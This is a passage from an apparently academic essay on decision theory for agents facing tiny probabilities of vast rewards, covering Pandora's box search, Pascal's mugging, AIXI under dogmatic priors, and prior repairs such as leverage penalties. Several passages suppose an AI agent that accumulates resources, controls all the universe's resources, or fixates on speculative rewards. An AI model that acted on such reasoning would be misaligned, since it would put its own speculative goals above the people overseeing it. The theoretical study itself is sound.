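### Searching one hypothesis at a time

An agent may also be able to investigate one hypothesis and see the result before deciding whether to try another. Weitzman modelled this as a set of closed boxes in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Each box contains an unknown prize, independent of the others, and costs a known amount to open. The agent, whom Weitzman calls Pandora, can stop whenever she likes and keeps only the best prize she has found.

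The best strategy assigns each box a number called its reservation value. Suppose a box contains a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and opening it costs c. If Pandora already has a prize worth z, opening the box gains her R − z with probability p, so it is worth opening if p(R − z) is more than c. The reservation value is the z at which p(R − z) equals c, which is R − c/p.

Pandora opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when her best prize is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) points out that she can fix this order in advance, and that only the stopping point depends on what she finds. An observer who knows the prizes, probabilities and costs can therefore work out the order too.

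The rule favours long shots, even when their expected profit is lower:

| Box | Prize | Probability | Cost | Expected profit | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Long shot | 10,000 | 0.002 | 10 | 10 | 5,000 |

Pandora opens the long shot first. If it succeeds, she has 10,000 and doesn't need to pay for the ordinary box. If it fails, as it does 499 times in 500, she opens the ordinary box. If she opened the ordinary box first, she would want to open the long shot afterwards whatever she found. So by starting with the long shot she gains only the 10 she saves one time in 500, which raises her expected profit from 49.90 to 49.92.

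Weitzman's example is a company choosing between two technologies. The alpha process would save 100 or 55 with equal probability, while the omega process would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, and on its own it is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega. But if the company can try one and then the other, starting with omega is slightly better, at 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. Early work on a long shot can therefore be part of a sensible search, and whether the agent is fixated depends on whether it moves on when the long shot fails.

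Suppose the running example has twenty boxes, where box n costs 1 to open and holds a prize of 3^n with probability 1/2^n. The reservation values are 3^n − 2^n, so Pandora opens box 20 first and works back towards the more likely prizes, rather than descending without limit to less likely ones. She has a 58 percent chance of finding nothing in boxes 20 to 2, in which case she reaches box 1 after spending 19 units. With infinitely many boxes, she could not choose a first box, because every box has a lower reservation value than the next.

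Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If Pandora can open only one of the two boxes in the table, she should choose the ordinary one, which has the higher expected profit. An agent that must spend everything it has on its first project is in the same position. But if the long shot's prize were 100,000, its expected profit would be 190, and Pandora should choose it even if she could open only one box.

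The rule also assumes that prizes are independent. If Pandora learns about other boxes by opening one, that box may be worth opening for the information. In the running example as originally stated, exactly one hypothesis is true, so a failure makes the remaining hypotheses more likely, and Weitzman's order may no longer be the best one. Finally, the rule assumes that Pandora pays a definite price to open a box and then knows for certain what prize it holds. If the agent can always run one more experiment on a hypothesis, it may never count that box as opened and move on to the next.

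### Effort that serves many hypotheses

Some work helps test several hypotheses. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) studies boxes that Pandora can open only after opening certain others. She may need to start with an expensive box that contains little, because it leads to better ones. Similarly, a laboratory is expensive and brings no prize by itself, but an agent may need one to test many hypotheses.

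Suppose a unit of general effort raises the agent's chance of success by the same small amount under every hypothesis. Its value is that amount times the total of all the weights. A unit of effort devoted to one hypothesis is worth its effect on the chance of success under that hypothesis times that hypothesis's weight. With equal rewards in the running example, the largest weight is half the total, so general effort is better if it is more than half as effective as effort devoted to the hypothesis with the largest weight. With R(n) = 3^n and twenty hypotheses, the largest weight is about a third of the total, so general effort needs to be only about a third as effective.

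An agent that thinks a vast reward may exist, but doesn't know where, may therefore do best to stay in good working order, gather resources, learn what kind of world it is in and keep its options open. This looks like ordinary prudence, even though the agent is weighing extravagant hypotheses. Preparing in this way makes sense only if the agent will have time to use what it learns. If there is no deadline and waiting always increases the expected reward, the agent may prepare forever.

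In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom applied a similar argument to an agent that puts the probability of infinite good, minus the probability of infinite bad, ahead of every finite consideration. He imagined that the most likely route to infinite good is a discovery in physics that lets our descendants create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger would then probably raise the chance that humanity survives to make the discovery and uses it well, while genocide would probably lower that chance. Bostrom thought the rule might make research into infinite possibilities a top priority, but would not necessarily require people to drop everything else, because a fairer, richer and better educated society would contribute indirectly.

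He was cautious about this conclusion because it depends on the assumption that one kind of infinite scenario is by far the most likely and that ordinary good conduct helps bring it about. Without an assumption like this, a tiny difference in probability could still make a bizarre or terrible action the better choice.

The argument also weakens the case for paying Pascal's mugger. Five dollars given to a malaria charity might help save a child who grows up to find a way into other dimensions and rescue as many people. Both this story and the mugger's are absurdly unlikely, and it isn't obvious which is more likely. The agent has to compare the total chance of a vast reward from each use of the money, including through routes that nobody has mentioned. That comparison may still favour a speculative project. General resources also don't help if the hypotheses make incompatible demands, as when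 two rival gods each punish worship of the other.

### An agent that spends everything on physics

Suppose an artificial agent with roughly utilitarian values controls all the resources in the known universe. It notices a few oddities in physics that give it a slim chance of expanding beyond that universe, with an enormous reward if it succeeds. Whether it would devote all its resources to improving its model of fundamental physics depends on the returns to that research.

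Suppose that using all the agent's resources in the ordinary way is worth 1, and using half of them is worth half as much. Expansion has a 1 in a billion chance of being possible and would be worth a trillion, so the physics hypothesis has a weight of 1,000. If research has constant returns, the agent puts all its resources into research. It does the same if research has square-root returns, because even the last unit of resources put into research adds 500 times as much expected value as ordinary use would.

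But research can have diminishing returns. Suppose that, if expansion is possible, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−kx), where x is the share of resources spent on research. The agent stops adding research when another unit would add no more than ordinary use, which happens at x = ln(1,000k)/k. If k is 1,000, a thousandth of the resources is enough for a 63 percent chance of success, and the agent spends 1.4 percent of its resources on research. If k is 10, it spends 92 percent. If k is 1, it spends everything.

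A larger reward has little effect when returns diminish quickly. With k = 1,000, making the reward a million times larger raises the share of effort the agent gives physics from 1.4 to 2.8 percent. The agent would put all its effort into physics only if the reward were about 10^440 or more. That is far larger than any ordinary estimate of the size of the universe, but Knuth's up-arrow notation can express a larger number in a few symbols, so diminishing returns alone don't protect an agent that takes promises of rewards that large seriously.

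If the agent can finish the research with a small part of its resources, it can investigate first and still have the rest for other plans if the research fails, whereas research that uses up everything would leave it with nothing after a failure. Much of what it learns about physics would also help with energy, computing and survival, so an observer who sees the agent doing a lot of physics should check whether the work serves one speculation or many plans.

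*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who faces a similar choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research with a tiny chance of bringing about infinitely many future lives. A donor's gift is usually small compared with the whole field, so the last dollar achieves almost as much as the first, and the donor has little reason to divide the gift. Diminishing returns to research don't provide a reason either, because any increase in the chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite good. But the person whose life the donor saves might also contribute to the discovery, so both gifts have some chance of leading to infinitely many lives. A donor who maximises that chance would choose the gift that raises it more, which is probably funding the research directly.

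## Check whether evidence ends the pursuit

An agent that puts a lot of effort into an unlikely hypothesis does limited damage if it gives up after enough failures. Whether it gives up depends on how much each failure lowers the probability it assigns to the hypothesis and how much it could still gain by continuing.

### A search that ends and one that doesn't

The figures in this example are new calculations, not results from the literature. Suppose an agent believes there is a 1 percent chance that a hidden reward exists. If it exists, the agent finds it on attempt n with probability 1/2^n. Each attempt reduces the agent's total reward by 1, and the agent can stop at any time.

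If the reward is a million, the first attempt has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 5,000. Each failure halves the odds that the reward exists, so the expected reward of the next attempt roughly halves too. After 12 failures it is 1.23, and the agent tries again. After 13 it is 0.62, which is less than the attempt costs, and the agent stops. By then the agent puts the probability that the reward exists at about 1 in 811,000. If the reward were a thousand times larger, the agent would make only ten more attempts.

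Now suppose that the reward is 3^n if it comes on attempt n. After 20 failures, the agent believes there is only about a 1 in 100 million chance that the reward exists. But if it does exist, attempt 21 has an even chance of yielding about 10.5 billion, so the attempt's expected reward is about 50. Each further failure halves the odds that the reward exists and triples its size, so the next attempt is worth one and a half times as much as the last. The agent therefore never chooses to stop, and if there is no reward, it continues until its resources run out.

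This agent takes the evidence into account. If there is no reward, it correctly becomes ever more certain that there is none. It keeps trying because the promised reward grows faster than its probability falls. If the promised reward grew by a factor of 1.9 with each attempt instead of 3, repeated failure would eventually end the search, however large the first promised reward was.

The agent also has to plan ahead to start at all. Each of the first eleven attempts is a net loss by itself, so an agent that considers only the next attempt never makes one, but an agent that plans at least sixteen attempts ahead does start.

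Failure is weaker evidence against a hypothesis that is vague about when the reward will come. Suppose the reward is a million again, but comes on attempt n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. After 13 failures, a reward that exists would still be undiscovered 1 time in 14, instead of 1 time in 8,192. The agent now gives up after 99 failures, when the probability that the reward exists has fallen to about 1 in 9,900.

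### Why more data doesn't help under a universal prior

In the hidden-reward example, the hypothesis of no reward, which has a probability of 99 percent, gains whatever probability the extravagant hypotheses lose. The running example has no such hypothesis. Suppose that under hypothesis n, a reward of 3^n arrives on day n. After 20 days without a reward, the agent has ruled out the first 20 hypotheses. Hypothesis 21 now has a probability of 1/2, hypothesis 22 has 1/4, and so on. These are the same probabilities the agent started with, but each now applies to a reward about 3.5 billion times larger.

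A universal prior includes ordinary hypotheses, but evidence can't favor them by enough to end the pursuit. Suppose an agent watches 100 tosses of a fair coin. A short program that treats the tosses as random gives the sequence that occurred a probability of 1/2^100. A program that stores the whole sequence and then promises a vast reward predicts the tosses with certainty, but storing them takes about 100 extra bits, which divides the program's prior probability by about 2^100. The two effects cancel, so the 100 tosses barely change the odds between the short program and programs that promise a vast reward.

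De Blanc's proof works after any finite history for a similar reason. An experiment may refute a million extravagant hypotheses, but infinitely many others fit everything the agent has seen, and the agent's expected utilities still diverge.

### Promises that no trial can refute

The hidden reward could at least be tested. A hypothesis that predicts a reward on attempt 7 is false if attempt 7 fails. Other hypotheses put the reward at the end of a long routine. Suppose one of them has a probability of 1 in a million and predicts a reward of 2 billion if the agent performs a ritual every day for 1,000 days. Each day of the ritual has a cost of 1. At the start, the expected reward is 2,000 and the total cost is 1,000. After 900 days, the probability is still 1 in a million, because every hypothesis predicted 900 days without a reward. But the remaining cost is only 100, so the agent has more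 reason to continue than it had to start.

On day 1,000, the agent will find out whether the promise was true. But if the reward goes only to an agent that never deviates from the ritual, it will never find out, because every finite record is consistent with both the promise and its denial.

Sometimes the evidence can't settle the part of the hypothesis that determines the reward. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes someone who hears the results of a series of coin tosses and has to work out the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but not the denomination. If an agent's reward depended on the denomination, the agent would still have to rely on its prior, however many tosses it heard.

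Threats can go untested for a different reason. An agent can easily test a threat of punishment for leaving its routine, but only by leaving it. A comment on the forum post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* contrasts two such threats. The agent soon rules out a hell where its routine would bring almost no reward, because it follows the routine and the rewards keep coming. But following the routine can't rule out a hell that returns exactly the rewards and observations the agent would ordinarily expect.

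Such a threat works best if the punishment is permanent. In the earlier example of a dogmatic prior, the routine earned 0.2 a day, the untried alternative would earn 1 a day if the threat was false, and the threat had a probability of 0.9. Suppose the agent loses only one day's reward for deviating, and each day counts for 1 percent less than the day before. Trying the alternative is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.278 a day on average, which is more than 0.2, so the agent tries it once and learns whether the threat was real. If the punishment is permanent, trying the alternative is worth only 0.1 a day, so the agent never does.

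### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved their results about such threats for AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with a universal prior over computable environments, updates it by conditionalization, and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards count for less, so the total can't be infinite. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute a universal prior exactly.

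With bounded rewards and finitely many actions and observations, AIXI passes the earlier checks because every policy has a finite expected value and at least one policy is best. It can't chase ever less likely hypotheses without end, but it can still fixate on one.

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior, any computable policy and a small number ε. They then define a hell environment that produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities the ordinary prior gives them, as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, the reward is 0 forever.

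The dogmatic prior mixes the hell environment, with weight 1/2, and the ordinary prior, with weight ε/2. It is still universal because it gives every computable environment some probability. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for hell and ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary prior, or about 99 percent and 1 percent when ε = 0.01.

If AIXI deviates from the policy, it gets no reward if hell is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is 0.0099 when ε is 0.01. Following the policy has the same expected value as under the ordinary prior, because hell imitates that prior until AIXI deviates. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as the expected value of the policy's future rewards is more than ε under the ordinary prior, updated on everything AIXI has seen.

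As in the earlier example, obeying gives AIXI no evidence against the threat, so it still assigns hell a 99 percent probability however long it lives. If the routine really yields a reward of 0.2 a step, AIXI will learn this and have good reason to think the routine is worth more than 0.01.

The policy can be very poor. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI might follow a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It would average 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average about 1/2. AIXI can also keep playing one low-paying slot machine and never try the others.

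A prior this bad needn't look very strange. Leike and Hutter measured the difference between their bad machine and an ordinary one by how many extra bits each needs to run the other's programs. With ε = 1/1,000, the bad machine needs only ten extra bits to run any ordinary program. To run the bad machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs enough extra bits to describe the policy and ε, and a simple policy takes few bits to describe.

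Anyone who can force the agent to deviate can test the threat. If the world is ordinary, a single reward above zero after the deviation reduces the probability of the hell environment to zero, so the threat no longer affects the agent's choices. But AIXI would never choose to run this test, and a more elaborate prior could delay hell until the second or hundredth deviation.

### When the threat fails, and what exploration costs

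Leike and Hutter describe two kinds of agent that such a threat doesn't deter. The first cares only about the next reward, and it succeeds at predicting sequences because it doesn't mind going to hell afterwards. The second considers only environments in which it can always get back from one state to another, so no mistake is permanent. If this agent also looks further ahead as time passes, its results approach the best possible, because it loses only a limited amount of reward by testing an option, while the knowledge it gains stays useful for longer and longer.

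AIXI's hypotheses include all computable environments, even ones with permanent traps, so neither exception covers it. A designer could instead force the agent to explore, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. In every computable environment, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best value still available to it tends to zero, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

The qualification "still available" matters because, as Leike and Hutter point out, an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap, where rewards may be very low but no policy would do better. BayesExp also has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. An agent that always explores will eventually find a real hell, but refusing to explore can keep it in a poor routine to avoid an imaginary one. The theory of AIXI doesn't determine which risk is worse, because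 that depends on how common real traps are, which the prior was supposed to estimate.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, though other agents may do better in particular environments. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is still optimal in this sense, because its expected reward is calculated using the same prior that makes it obey its dogma.

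Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the test. But Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior and the test uses an ordinary one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They also show that if the test uses certain universal priors, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

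Pareto optimality avoids the choice of weights, but every policy satisfies it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy, if a second policy does better in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The second policy does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

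*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts these results. It still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but says that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

One response is to look for a natural machine and rule out the strange ones. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried this, weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine doesn't solve the problem either, because the reference machine still has to be chosen.

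Spreading probability over many machines does not help either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studied a predictor that starts with a distribution over universal machines and updates it on a set of sequences. He proved that any such mixture is equivalent to the universal prior of some single machine, so someone still has to choose the starting weights. This is tolerable for prediction because a predictor's total excess error on a sequence is finite, although a bad machine can make it arbitrarily large, and the average excess error of Young's predictor tends to zero as the set grows. His proof covers sequences that arrive whatever the predictor does, so it does not apply to the dogmatic agent, which never sees the data it needs.

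### Theorems that promise convergence

Some Bayesians have hoped that the choice of prior matters little in the long run, because evidence will lead different agents to the truth. Some theorems support this hope. For example, the statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 that an agent watching repeated tosses of a coin or die is essentially certain to converge on the true chances, whatever they are, if its prior gives some probability to every region of possible chances.

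The guarantee no longer holds when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes. Freedman showed that an agent can give some probability to every region around the true hypothesis and still become more and more certain of a false hypothesis, even on normal data. Some priors always lead to the truth in such cases, but most, in a topological sense, don't.

A weaker guarantee holds for every prior. The agent gives probability zero to the set of hypotheses under which it would fail to converge. Belot argues that this is a defect in Bayesianism, because the exceptions are negligible only according to the agent's own prior, and the agent must be certain it will succeed even when failure is typical.

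Belot's argument applies to a problem like an agent's decision about when to give up. Suppose an agent watches a machine that pays out on some days and not on others, and wants to know whether the payments will eventually stop for good. No finite record can prove the answer. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen so far, some further data would make it think a permanent stop is at least as likely as not, and other data would make it think a permanent stop is less likely than not.

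If this agent sees a run of days that brings its probability for "finitely many" to at least one half, then a run that brings it below one half, and so on without end, it will keep changing its mind forever. Yet it gave probability zero to the set of all sequences that could cause this. A closed-minded prior doesn't avoid the problem, because once no further data can change the agent's answer, some continuations make that answer wrong.

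Belot shows that such sequences are typical, in the same topological sense. If two players take turns adding days to the record, the second can always make sure that the finished sequence keeps the agent changing its mind, whatever the first player adds. But as Belot acknowledges, a set can be typical in this sense and still have probability zero under reasonable probability measures. If payments come from a random process unrelated to the agent's prior, the agent may be at little risk. The result is more worrying if someone who knows the agent's prior controls the payments, since that person can act as the second player.

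Belot considers the reply that these sequences are sceptical fantasies of the kind everyone ignores. He answers that observation eventually rules out every false sequence here, whereas it never exposes the error in a sceptical fantasy. The agent still can't settle the question, even though it sees all the data.

Convergence may not end a pursuit, even where it is certain. The agent searching for a reward of 3^n converges perfectly, since its probability for a reward that doesn't exist tends to zero, but it keeps searching. The convergence theorems also assume that the agent sees the data whatever it does, which isn't true of AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

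### Changing the utility function

AIXI maximises only a stream of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that assign a utility to each complete history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

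Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give an example much like Yudkowsky's, in which an agent always gains by waiting another day even though its utility can't exceed 1.

Continuity also rules out a utility function that gives 1 to a history in which the agent never leaves its routine and 0 to every other history. A history in which the agent first deviates after a billion steps matches the perfect history until then, but its utility is 0 instead of 1. So an agent with continuous utility can't care about a prize that depends on the whole of an endless future but on no finite part of it. Continuity also implies that utility is bounded, because only finitely many actions and observations are possible at each step. Wyeth and Hutter's result therefore doesn't apply to an agent whose rewards grow without limit.

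Wyeth and Hutter are mainly concerned with hypotheses whose programs stop producing observations. No algorithm can find and remove all of these programs, so AIXI's probabilities for what it will see next can add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and suggest that the missing probability could equally represent ignorance about what comes next.

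The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 1 in 2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. If ending means death, with no further reward, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action. If ending means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst, it expects a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers the risky action.

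The death reading also depends on where zero lies on the scale of rewards. Death counts as zero reward, so it is the worst outcome when all other rewards are positive and the best when they are all negative. In the negative case, an agent may seek death. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter had earlier found suicidal behaviour of this kind.

An agent that assumes the worst wherever its hypotheses make no prediction won't pursue a huge reward that might be there. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that this pessimism is justified, and in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth calls it one line of evidence that needs further study. Pessimism also wouldn't help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because that agent's hell is a hypothesis with a definite probability rather than an outcome its hypotheses leave unpredicted.

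## Repair the prior

If evidence won't end the pursuit, we can change the agent instead. A prior whose probabilities fall fast enough can offset any given growth in reward. Suppose R(n) = 3^n in the running example, but hypothesis n has probability 3/(4^n) instead of 1/(2^n), so the probabilities still sum to 1. Backing hypotheses 1, 2 and 3 now has expected values of 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27, so the agent backs the most likely one. An action that yields a reward of 3^n under every hypothesis n has an expected value of 9.

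This prior works only because it was chosen to fit these rewards. If the rewards grow like 5^n, multiplying them by the same probabilities gives 3.75, 4.69, 5.86 and so on, and the agent again chases ever less likely hypotheses. De Blanc proved that under a universal prior, the expected utility sums don't converge for any unbounded computable utility function, so a general repair has to tie a hypothesis's probability to the size of its reward, or to something that limits the reward.

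The repaired prior must also work after the agent updates on evidence. A sum that starts out finite stays finite under updating, as the first check showed, but an overly strict prior is a harder problem. If the prior makes large rewards so improbable that no observation could make them credible, the agent will ignore real opportunities along with false promises.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that any one person is unlikely to be in a position to affect a great many others. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) turns this into a "leverage penalty", under which the agent has only about a 1 in N chance of being in a position to decide the fate of N people.

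Suppose that in a world of N people, at most ten people can share responsibility for any decisive event, and at most ten such events settle any one person's fate. Then at most 100 people help decide each person's fate, so there are at most 100N pairs of a person and someone who helps decide that person's fate. Someone who helps decide the fates of X people is the decider in X of these pairs, so at most 100N/X people can have that much power. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

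Leaving out the factor of 100, a mugger who promises to save N lives offers N × 1/N = 1 expected life, whatever N is, so he gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But capping each term doesn't make the sum converge. If R(n) = 3^n, probabilities inversely proportional to the rewards would be 2/3^n. Every bet would then be worth exactly 2, and the expected reward of an action that is rewarded under every hypothesis would be 2 + 2 + 2 + ..., which diverges.

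Yudkowsky gives an example with a probability of 1/N of saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) of saving N + 1, and so on, where N is 3↑↑↑3. Each term again contributes one life, so the expected number of lives is infinite. The sum of the probabilities is also infinite, so they couldn't all belong to one prior. The penalty also lets the agent haggle. If five dollars seems too much for one expected life, the agent can offer the mugger a penny to save 1/500 as many people. The penalty makes the mugger 500 times more likely to save that smaller number, so the agent still buys one expected life with the penny.

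Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. A hypothesis that takes L bits to describe and lets the agent affect N lives gets a probability of about 1/2^L × 1/N. Its contribution to expected value is at most 1/2^L, and for complete programs these contributions sum to no more than 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to the combined prior because its probabilities have no computable lower bound. Short programs can produce values of N that outgrow any computable function of the program's number.

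### Strong evidence of large stakes

The title of Yudkowsky's post refers to an agent that applies the penalty too strictly. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, which is 10^(10^100), for five dollars. The agent puts the chance that the offer is real at 1 in a googolplex and declines. The mugger tears open the sky and shows the agent the machinery. The agent still declines, because overcoming such a low prior would take on the order of a googol (10^100) bits of evidence, more than a human brain could take in. The chance that its neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the scene would always be higher than 1 in a googolplex.

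The same agent would also reject well-supported physics. In the post, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people if humanity doesn't destroy itself first. If the equations were true, people alive today could affect a googolplex lives, so the agent rejects the equations no matter how well they fit the data.

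Yudkowsky first replies that the penalty does no such damage at the scale of the visible universe. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and he takes 10^80 centuries of life as a rough figure for what the reachable galaxies could support. The prior probability of being among the few who decide the fate of so much life is about 1 in 10^68. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. A person's experiences provide enough evidence if they are 10^68 times more likely for an inhabitant of early Earth than for someone else. If most of those who have such experiences are in simulations, the evidence is weaker, but the penalty itself doesn't require anyone to believe that.

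His second reply concerns the agent's actions rather than its beliefs. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. Seeing it raises the probability that he is from 1/N to 10^9/N, so the offer is worth a billion expected lives and the agent pays. The offer's value depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the size of the promise, so the agent would pay just as readily if the mugger had named a much larger N.

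That calculation leaves out complexity. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits more to describe than an ordinary explanation, the agent must divide the billion lives by 2^100, which leaves about 10^−21 of a life, so it keeps its five dollars. It would need about 70 more bits of evidence before the offer was worth one life. An agent with the combined penalty still responds to evidence, but it may need much more than one spectacle.

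Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that pays while still almost certain that paying does no good. He said he would react to the hole in the sky by concluding that his prior had been wrong. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 1 in 10^100 and then sees evidence for it of 10^10 to 1 should ask whether the original probability was justified, rather than settle on 1 in 10^90.

This is sensible advice for a person, but it's hard to build into a Bayesian agent. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1 in a billion to seeing the sky open, and knows that it would then give the mugger's story a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the rules of probability, it must already give the story at least 1 in a trillion, and a trillionth of 3↑↑↑3 lives is enough to make it pay before it sees the sky open. Yudkowsky's mugger makes much the same argument. Yudkowsky answers that a reasoner with limited computing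 power can't work out everything its beliefs imply, so it may revise its priors when the evidence arrives without having accounted for the revision in advance. He concedes that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards and "a tad underspecified" as a design, and calls the problem wide open.

So an agent that strictly conditionalizes on a leverage prior won't revise in this way. To predict what an agent that does revise will do, one needs to know both its prior and what triggers a revision.

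### Penalising the range of utilities

Hanson's counting argument is about people, but not every reward consists of lives saved. A reward could also be one being's enormously intense pleasure, or a number on a screen that the agent cares about. Yudkowsky notes that the argument also works for points in a network of causes and effects, since only a small fraction of them can be in a unique position to affect a vast number of others. But it still doesn't cover a large reward that arises at a single point.

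A more general formula uses r, the difference in expected utility between the best and worst policies under a given hypothesis. It multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that shrinks as r grows, and discards any hypothesis for which r is infinite. If the factor halves the probability for every 100 units of r, a hypothesis can add at most about 53 times its original probability to the difference between two policies, so the total difference is finite.

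If every policy earns the same vast reward under a hypothesis, its r is zero and the penalty doesn't apply to it. Like the unpreventable asteroid, such a hypothesis makes no difference to the choice, so the agent should compare policies by the differences between their rewards.

The penalty can grow too fast with the stakes. If a hypothesis's probability halves for every 100 units at stake, the penalty is 10,000 bits for a million units and 10^78 bits for 10^80 units. An agent that counted each century of life as a unit could then never believe that Earth's future mattered on the scale Yudkowsky describes, although the leverage penalty for that belief is only 226 bits. It's safer to divide each probability by r whenever r is more than 1. No hypothesis then adds more than its original probability to the difference in expected value between two policies, and the penalty for stakes of 10^80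 units is about 266 bits.

### Whole universes

A leverage penalty also has trouble with hypotheses about how large the universe is, rather than how important the agent is within it. If a universe can hold one person whose decision affects 3↑↑↑3 others, it can presumably hold 3↑↑↑3 people making ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a sandwich. Suppose these people think so alike that when one decides well, nearly all do. A policy that slightly improves each of their lives then makes a vast difference in total, even though nobody occupies an unusual position. Hanson's counting argument gives no reason to think this universe improbable, and its description is short.

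Uncertainty about the size of the universe can therefore make expected utilities diverge for an agent that cares about everyone, even if it never meets a mugger. Counting only the agent's own causal influence doesn't repair the prior, because it changes only what the agent values or how it counts the results of its choices.

A defender of penalties could reply that short descriptions may be a poor guide to how likely such universes are. Perhaps a prior that properly accounted for how an observer comes to find itself in a particular universe would give the largest ones much less probability than their short programs would. This might be true, but nobody has shown how such a prior would work. The defender could also reply that an agent needn't accept every infinite mixture of hypotheses as a possible state of belief, and can confine itself to mixtures for which the sums converge. That is consistent,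 but it restates what the repair has to achieve, and it's of little use to someone whose present beliefs about the universe already give sums that don't converge.

The range penalty does cover this case, since r is enormous in a universe where everyone's sandwiches are at stake. The agent becomes almost certain that the universe is small, but only because it would care so much if the universe were large.

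### Discounting large claims

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that we should treat an estimate of how much good an action does as evidence to combine with a prior, rather than as the answer. He argued that the wilder the estimate is, the less it should change our beliefs.

Suppose the true values of actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth x, and the claim has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of x. Bayes' rule averages the prior mean and the claim, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. The prior mean gets a weight of 1 and the claim gets 1/x², so the adjusted estimate is (x × 1/x²)/(1 + 1/x²), or x/(1 + x²).

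A claim of 1 gives an adjusted estimate of 0.5, a claim of 10 gives 0.099, and a claim of 1,000 gives 0.001. Past x = 1, a larger claim lowers the estimate, so a mugger facing this agent would do best to promise very little.

The result depends on the size of the error as well as the prior. If the error stays at 1 however large the claim, the adjusted estimate is x/2, which grows without limit. The assumption that the error grows with the claim fits a stranger in an alley, who can say "a googolplex" as easily as "ten", better than it fits a careful measurement.

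Heavier tails alone don't easily undo the adjustment. A Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom makes extreme values far more common than a normal distribution does, but if the errors are as before, the adjusted estimate still falls, roughly as 3/x. With any prior that has a finite mean, the adjusted estimate returns to that mean as the claim grows. A Cauchy distribution has no mean, and its density falls like 1/v² for large values v. With that prior, the adjusted estimate levels off at about 0.95. If the density falls only like 1/v^1.5, the estimate grows like the square root of the claim.

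Larger claims can overcome the adjustment more easily when errors multiply the true value instead of adding to it. Suppose the logarithm of an action's value v has a standard normal distribution, and the logarithm of the claim x equals log v plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted estimate is then about 1.28 times the square root of x, or about 1,284 for a claim of a million. If the prior density instead falls like 1/v³, the adjusted estimate is about 0.22x, so a claim ten times as large makes the estimate ten times as large. Both priors have finite means, but the estimate still grows without limit as the claim grows.

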